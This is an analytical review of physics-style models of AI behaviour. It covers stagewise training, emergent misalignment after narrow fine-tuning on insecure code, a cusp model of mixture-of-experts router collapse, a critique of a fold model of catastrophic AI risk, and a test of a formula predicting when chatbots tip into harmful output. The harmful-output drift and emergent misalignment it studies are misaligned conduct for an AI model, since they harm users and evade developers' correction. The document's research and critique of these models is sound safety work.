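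In its first 900 steps the language model learned which token usually follows another. By step 6,500 it had learned common short phrases, and by step 17,000 it had built its induction heads. The heads that later formed this induction circuit had begun to work together before step 6,500, before the model's output changed measurably. Hoogland and colleagues tied eight of the ten stages to a change in structure or behaviour. Their method doesn't require knowing the mechanism in advance, unlike the restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues. But they marked the stages on a finished curve and then looked for changes to match.

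In three of the ten stages, k fell in a way that the usual examples of Bayesian transitions do not predict. Hoogland and colleagues noted that a fall in k at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but said a full explanation remains an open problem. They describe the link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training as an analogy.

Recent work has added cases but has not settled this point. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) studied a toy agent that learns to reach a goal, and found that each rapid improvement came with a rise in the estimate of k. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar. It matched each drop in the loss to a new internal representation of the grammar's hidden structure, but did not calculate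 how much data each stage should need.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 researchers began to describe emergent misalignment, a safety problem in which broad bad behaviour appears after narrow training, in similar terms. For example, a model trained further on insecure code may start giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), which summarises this work, calls phase transitions in such training "an established empirical phenomenon".

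The studies measure different things. In one, the researchers let the extra training add only a single adjustable direction to a layer's parameters, so that they could track it. Models of several families and sizes learned the misaligned direction within a narrow window of training steps. Arnold and Lörch built order parameters to locate the change in the model's behaviour, and found that it came well after the peak in the gradient norm, which is the steepness of the loss at the network's current parameters. They suggested using that peak as an early warning.

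In both studies, the researchers identified a rapid change during training from the records of completed runs. A physicist would also want to know whether the window in which the change happens narrows as the models grow. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* proposes a law for the delay between the peak and the change in behaviour, but leaves a rigorous proof for this kind of training open.

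The early warning also needs to be tested on harmless training runs. If the gradient norm peaks whenever a model learns something new, most alarms will be false.

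## Fold, cusp and tipping-point models of AI behaviour

Research on training takes most of its ideas from statistical physics. A few recent models of AI are closer to the catastrophe theory of the 1970s, because each describes both a gradual change and a jump with one short equation. They concern a component of large language models, the risk of an AI disaster, and the moment when a chatbot's answers turn harmful.

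### A cusp in a mixture-of-experts router

Many large language models have mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to one or a few of several sub-networks, called experts. This lets the model have many more parameters without much more computation per token. But the router may start to favour a few experts and leave the rest almost idle. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, asked whether simple feedback could make this happen suddenly.

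His model has two experts, each with a score. The router picks an expert at random, with a probability proportional to e^(score/T). The temperature T sets how much the scores matter. When the router picks an expert, that expert's score rises by a small amount proportional to R, the reinforcement strength. Both scores also decay at a rate γ. Finally, one expert may have a steady outside advantage h, for example because the data suit it better. If each step is small, the random choices average out, and the difference y between the two scores obeys

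dy/dt = R tanh(y/2T) − γy + h

The tanh term is the difference between the two experts' shares of the tokens, so the busier expert keeps gaining while decay pulls the scores back together. With only one state variable, the equation always has a potential:

V = γy²/2 − 2RT log cosh(y/2T) − hy

The control parameters are R, the splitting factor, and h, the normal factor. When h is zero and R is below 2γT, V has one valley, and the experts share the tokens equally. When R rises above 2γT, V has two valleys, one for each expert. Close to the point R = 2γT, h = 0, the equation reduces to the standard cusp.

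Suppose γ and T are both 1 and R is 4. With no outside advantage, the router settles into sending 98% of the tokens to one expert. If that is expert 1 and h then moves slowly against it, expert 1 still has 85% of the tokens when h reaches −1.07. At that point its valley disappears and its share drops to less than 1%. It recovers only if h rises to 1.07. These figures come from the full equation. The cubic approximation, which is accurate only near the tip, puts the edges at about ±0.94.

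At rest, the difference u between the two shares satisfies

u = tanh((Ru + h)/(2γT))

This is Weiss's equation for a magnet, with R/(2γT) in place of T_c/T. It is only an approximation for real magnets, but in Kiselev's router every choice changes the same two scores, so the averaging becomes exact as the steps get smaller. The router therefore has a true bifurcation, although a system with only two parts cannot have a phase transition in the physicists' sense.

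### What the router experiments tested

Kiselev first simulated his own rule, routing tokens in batches. He moved h slowly up and then down, and the router switched experts at different values in the two directions. As R increased, the gap between those values widened about as much as the equation predicts. He then added a penalty ρ on uneven loads, which in the equation reduces R to R − ρ. The gap shrank and nearly closed around R − ρ = 2γT, again as predicted.

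These simulations confirm that the averaged equation describes the rule well. The evidence that the rule describes a real router is much weaker. Kiselev trained small networks with two experts on an artificial curve and on 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits. A large enough bias towards one expert made the router abandon the other, and errors increased. A balancing penalty reduced the damage. In one network, the upward and downward sweeps ended differently because the experts had swapped roles, so the difference is weak evidence for the loop in the equation.

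The main assumption is that an expert gains score simply by being chosen. During real training, a router's scores change in whatever way reduces the loss, so a chosen expert that does badly can lose score. The same feedback could plausibly still arise, because an expert that receives more tokens gets more training and may improve. Kiselev set R and γ by hand. An experimenter could test for the feedback in a real model by estimating R and γ from how the scores move after each choice, then predicting where the router will switch before sweeping the bias.

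The equation also leaves out features of full-sized routers. Many routers always pick the experts with the highest scores, so an expert that gets no tokens gets no training and may never recover. This differs from hysteresis because no reverse threshold exists. Kiselev saw such dead regions in his own experiments. He also cites a 2026 analysis of open models by C. Mouzouni, in which loads were balanced early in training, then specialised, and later changed again as balance gave way to quality. With R, γ and h fixed, the difference between two scores can only move steadily towards a resting value, so the equation could produce those phases only if R, γ or h changed during training.

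Real layers also have more than two experts, which changes the geometry. For N experts, Kiselev calculated only that the balanced state becomes unstable at R = NγT, which is R = 8 with eight experts and γ = T = 1. But solving his equations with one expert leading and the other seven tied shows that an unbalanced state appears at about R = 4.25. At R = 5, a balanced router is stable, and so is one that sends 94% of its tokens to a single expert. A random disturbance could therefore make a router collapse well below Kiselev's threshold, even if no expert has an outside advantage.

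### Perrier's fold and the size of disasters

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses a fold to connect sudden changes in AI systems with the probability of extreme losses, and cites Zeeman's 1976 article. His state variable x is some attribute of an AI system, such as its degree of misalignment. His control, written here as c, might be computing power, data, "agenticness" or the strength of an attack, and he says its meaning is open to debate. The paper has no data and Perrier calls the model a toy, so the first thing to check is the mathematics.

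He treats c as a random quantity that sometimes exceeds a threshold c₀. Below the threshold the loss Y is zero, and above it the loss increases with x. His theorem states that for large y

Pr(Y > y) = Pr(c ≥ c₀ + η(y))

where the offset η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. If this were true, the probability of an enormous loss would be almost the same as the probability of crossing the threshold, and a regulator could control one by controlling the other.

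The two sides cannot stay equal if every loss is finite. As y grows, the left-hand side then falls to zero, while the right-hand side approaches the probability of crossing the threshold, which Perrier assumes is greater than zero. The theorem therefore holds only if infinite losses have a positive probability. To get large losses close to the threshold, Perrier assumes that the new state grows without bound as c falls towards c₀.

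A fold does the opposite. His example is V = x³ − cx, with the threshold at zero. For positive c its valley is at x = √(c/3), so the state is close to zero just past the threshold and grows only as the square root of the distance beyond it. If the loss is x², a loss of 100 requires c = 300, and a loss of 10,000 requires c = 30,000. The offset rises with the loss. Perrier's own formula for it, η(y) ≈ Cy^(1/(mp)), rises too. (Here m is the power of the distance in the state, 1/2 for a fold, and p is the power of the state in the loss.)

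The formula also reverses the change he describes, in which a safe state disappears when c passes the threshold. V = x³ − cx has no resting state below the threshold and gains one above it. Reversing the sign of c would make the safe state disappear, but the formula would then have no state for the system to jump to.

Correcting the offset removes the main result. With a fold and a loss of x², the loss is proportional to c − c₀, so extreme losses are exactly as rare as extreme values of c. If c − c₀ follows a standard bell curve, the probability of a loss above 1 is about one in 740, and that of a loss above 2 is about one in a billion. The loss has a heavy tail (extreme values are fairly common) only if the modeller assumes one for c.

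Perrier also mentions a state that varies as an inverse power of the distance from the threshold, which would give a heavy tail. For example, if the loss were 1/(c − c₀), it would exceed 100 whenever c was less than 0.01 past the threshold, and the probability of a loss above y would fall in proportion to 1/y. But a fold does not behave this way, and this would mean that systems barely past the threshold did far more harm than systems well past it.

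A sound version would need a second stable state at a finite distance, as in the cusp with b = 3. When a rises past 2 there, the state jumps from −1 to 2. It then stays at 1 or above until a falls to −2, when it jumps back. A system that has not jumped is never above −1. If the loss rises with the state, the probability of a loss at least as large as the one at x = 1 is the probability that a has passed 2 and the system has not since jumped back. This equivalence is useful, but it only separates systems that have jumped from those that have not. To estimate the probability of larger losses, a modeller would also need to measure how the control varies and how the loss grows. They would first have to identify the control, find a way to measure the state, and locate the threshold without waiting for a disaster.

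Even without a fold, if losses occur only above a threshold, the probability of a large loss can't exceed the probability of crossing it. Perrier's advice to look for critical parameters and keep systems away from them relies on this bound, and is reasonable if such a threshold exists. Yao (2025) makes a much stronger claim in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, that catastrophes are dense in nearly all complex networks. The paper cites Whitney's work in support, but in Whitney's maps between planes, folds lie along curves and cusps at isolated points.

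### Johnson and Huo's tipping formula

In October 2026 Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, published a formula in the journal *Patterns* for predicting when a chatbot will switch from desirable to undesirable output. Several news outlets covered it, including Live Science in *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. Undesirable output may be factually accurate, such as correct advice on self-harm. Johnson and Huo are most concerned about small models that run on phones without an internet connection, where no company can monitor or correct the output.

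They had worked out the formula in earlier papers, starting with Johnson and Huo's *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (April 2025). That paper analyses a single attention head, simplified as far as possible. Each token is a vector, or list of numbers. The dot product of two vectors, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, is large when the vectors are long and point the same way.

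To choose the next token, the head averages the vectors of all the tokens so far, giving more weight to those that have a larger dot product with the latest one. It then picks the token whose vector has the largest dot product with that average. Suppose the conversation starts with a prompt P, and the next token can be good (G) or bad (B). After n good tokens, the average is proportional to

e^(P·G) P + n e^(G·G) G

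The bad token wins when its dot product with this average exceeds the good token's, which happens once n passes

n* = e^(P·G − G·G) × P·(G − B) / G·(B − G)

Suppose P·G and G·G are both 1, P·B is 0.52 and G·B is 1.05. The prompt favours the good token by 0.48, but each good token that the head produces favours the bad one by 0.05. After nine good tokens, the good one still leads by 0.03. After ten, the bad one leads by 0.02 and the output tips. Each bad token then adds to the pull towards more bad tokens, so the output stays bad. If G·B were 1.02, tipping would take about 24 tokens, and if it were 1 or less, the output would never tip. If the prompt favours the bad token, the output is bad immediately.

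Anyone can repeat this derivation, but the jump comes from a threshold in how the head chooses the higher-scoring output. The gap between the two scores changes by the same small amount at each step, and the output flips when the gap changes sign. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports that Johnson and Huo describe possible answers as valleys in a landscape. The formula, however, contains no potential function.

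Delayed tipping depends on the lengths of the vectors. If all vectors had the same length, no token could have a larger dot product with G than G has with itself, so the gap would never close. Real transformers rescale vectors to similar lengths before each attention step. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, tested one complete transformer block with this rescaling, using 50 sets of random weights. The output tipped every time, on average about one step later than in the simple head. This is some evidence that delayed tipping survives rescaling, although the test did not use trained weights.

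The pair have since developed the idea further. *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) compares the head with a system of interacting spins. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) sets out the single-head mechanism for readers of *PNAS Nexus*. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) uses a model with one head in each of many layers.

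### Testing the formula on language models

A real model has many heads and thousands of tokens to choose from. Johnson and Huo (2026) therefore replaced single tokens with groups of phrases in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*. For the prompt "Is the Earth flat?", they averaged the vectors of six phrases such as "The Earth is round" to get a good centre, then did the same with phrases such as "The Earth is flat" to get a bad centre. They used vectors from the second-last layer of each model. Vectors from the first layer gave wrong predictions.

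That choice limits what the single-head derivation can explain. In Pythia-12B, the largest model they tested this way, the internal state briefly leaned towards the good answer in the early layers and then moved steadily towards the bad one. The layers in between formed most of this preference before the second-last layer, so the formula measures a preference that already exists.

The February 2026 paper tested six small models, GPT-2 and others like it, with 124 to 410 million parameters. The prompts were the question about the Earth, "Are vaccines dangerous?", "Is it fun to hurt people?" and, as a control, a question about the capital of France. The paper used the formula to predict whether the output would tip immediately or after a delay. The table leaves out the control question.

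| Test | Cases | Correct | Correct after leaving out two close calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, six models | 18 | 16 | 15 of 16 |
| May 2026, seven models including Pythia-12B | 21 | 19 | 18 of 19 |

Europa Press gives the figure of 18 out of 19, with seven models, for the *Patterns* paper. A rule that always predicts immediate tipping gets 13 of the 18 February cases right, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. Johnson and Huo report that comparison themselves, but their significance tests compare the formula with a coin toss. A rule that was right 72% of the time, as the simple one was, would get at least 16 of 18 right by luck about one time in eleven, even if the cases were independent, which they are not, since they share three prompts and the same sets of phrases.

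A more serious problem is that the February paper uses the same test to predict immediate tipping and to detect it. The researchers let the model produce one token, then predict immediate tipping if the conversation's vector has a larger dot product with the bad centre than with the good one. They record the outcome as the first step at which the same inequality holds, so an "immediate" prediction is correct by definition. The May paper makes its predictions in the same way.

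On these definitions, the 13 immediate cases in February had to count as successes. The formula could have failed in only the other five, and it was right in three of them. Even those five are a mild test, because the first check already rules out immediate tipping. The formula's distinctive prediction is the number of good tokens before the change, but the headline score only records whether that number is zero.

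Johnson and Huo also ran a check that doesn't use vectors. They had the six models write 300 tokens in answer to each prompt, and the chatbot Claude labelled each of the 704 sentences as good or bad. A person's labels agreed with Claude's. For 16 of the 18 outputs, the labels and the vectors agreed about whether bad content appeared. Both disagreements involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", which shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat". But the other 16 outputs all contained a bad sentence, so always predicting one would have been right just as often. The label "bad" also covered off-topic and garbled sentences, which small models like GPT-2 often produce.

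The estimated direction of the pull also depends on the choice of phrases. When the researchers resampled their six phrases, the direction was uncertain for many pairs of model and prompt, so they rely instead on the agreement of all six models about the Earth and vaccines.

### The order of questions and the forecast of 2025

Johnson said he was surprised by how much the order of a conversation matters, Europa Press reported. The team had asked the same AIs the same questions, about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm, in two orders. Every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other.

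The formula explains this only in part. It sums a contribution from each earlier piece of the conversation, and a sum is the same in any order. Reordering the questions can still change what comes before a particular question, and so how the model answers it. That answer then becomes part of the conversation. To show that the formula accounts for the result, one would have to calculate the sum before each question and predict each answer in turn.

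In their May paper, Johnson and Huo say their April 2025 preprint predicted patterns in a collection of chats that Stanford researchers released eleven months later, in March 2026. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The share of earlier content labelled as bad was the strongest predictor of a bad reply (odds ratio 4.7), ahead of a bad message from the user immediately before it (2.7). Conversation length made no clear difference.

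The main text of the preprint contains the formula, one worked example in which tipping comes after ten tokens, and the statement that output stays bad once it has tipped. It does not discuss users' messages over several turns or compare their effect with that of length. Those predictions come from a later extension of the formula to chats. The 2025 formula subtracts one step for every good word already in the prompt, so where delayed tipping is possible, a long harmless conversation should be closer to tipping than a short one. The lack of any effect of length fits poorly with this prediction.

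The Stanford result also has simpler explanations. A conversation that has dwelt on a delusion is likely to continue with it, and the share of earlier bad content measures this better than a single message does. Johnson and Huo argue that a persistent topic would make the two odds ratios about equal, but they give no strong reason for this. The 19 people were also in the collection because they had been harmed, and this kind of selection had already misled researchers looking for warning signals before ecological collapses. The test used the Stanford labels and calculated no dot products.

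Evidence about commercial chatbots is indirect for a similar reason, since outsiders cannot see the vectors. Johnson and Huo cite tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to risky prompts were harmful. In another of the group's studies, the rate for ten chatbots ranged from 31% to 100%. Johnson and Huo match features of these results to terms in the formula, such as harmful content leading to more harmful content. But the formula also allows a well-trained model never to tip, so without the vectors it would fit the results whether or not a chatbot tipped.

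Europa Press quoted no researchers besides the two physicists. The most useful criticism available is in their own papers, which report the simple rule's score, the trouble with negation and the uncertainty from the choice of phrases.

### Derivation, measurement and prediction

The potential for a loaded arch is derived from mechanics, while the one in Zeeman's model of dog aggression is assumed. The AI models are harder to classify this way, because two of them derive their equations from assumptions that nobody has confirmed in a working system.

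| | Router cusp | Fold model of AI risk | Chatbot formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the equation | Derived from an assumed rule for updating scores | Assumed, using a standard fold | Derived for one simplified attention head |
| Potential function | Yes | Yes, but it does not fit the theorem | None |
| Variables measured | Token shares in simulations and tiny networks | None | Vectors in seven open models |
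| Prediction before observation | Switching points, in simulations of the same rule | None | Formula published first, but success partly built into the test |

The router model would be the easiest to refute, because it makes the most precise predictions and developers can record the quantities it predicts. It may also matter least to the public, since many developers already balance their routers. Kiselev notes that one method adds a bias to each expert and adjusts it according to recent load, which is close to the feedback in his equation. A developer could gradually turn that adjustment down, then up again, to see whether a large router collapses at one setting and recovers at another.

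Johnson and Huo's formula would need a stricter test, which is feasible because computing a few dot products takes little compute. They could fix the phrases in advance and use recent open models that, unlike GPT-2, were trained to refuse harmful requests. Before any model answered, they could publish the predicted number of good sentences for each of several hundred prompts, including many where no tipping should occur. People who had not seen the predictions would label the answers. The formula should also have to beat a simple classifier trained on the same internal vectors. If it did, there would be some evidence for the warning light that Johnson and Huo want phones to carry.
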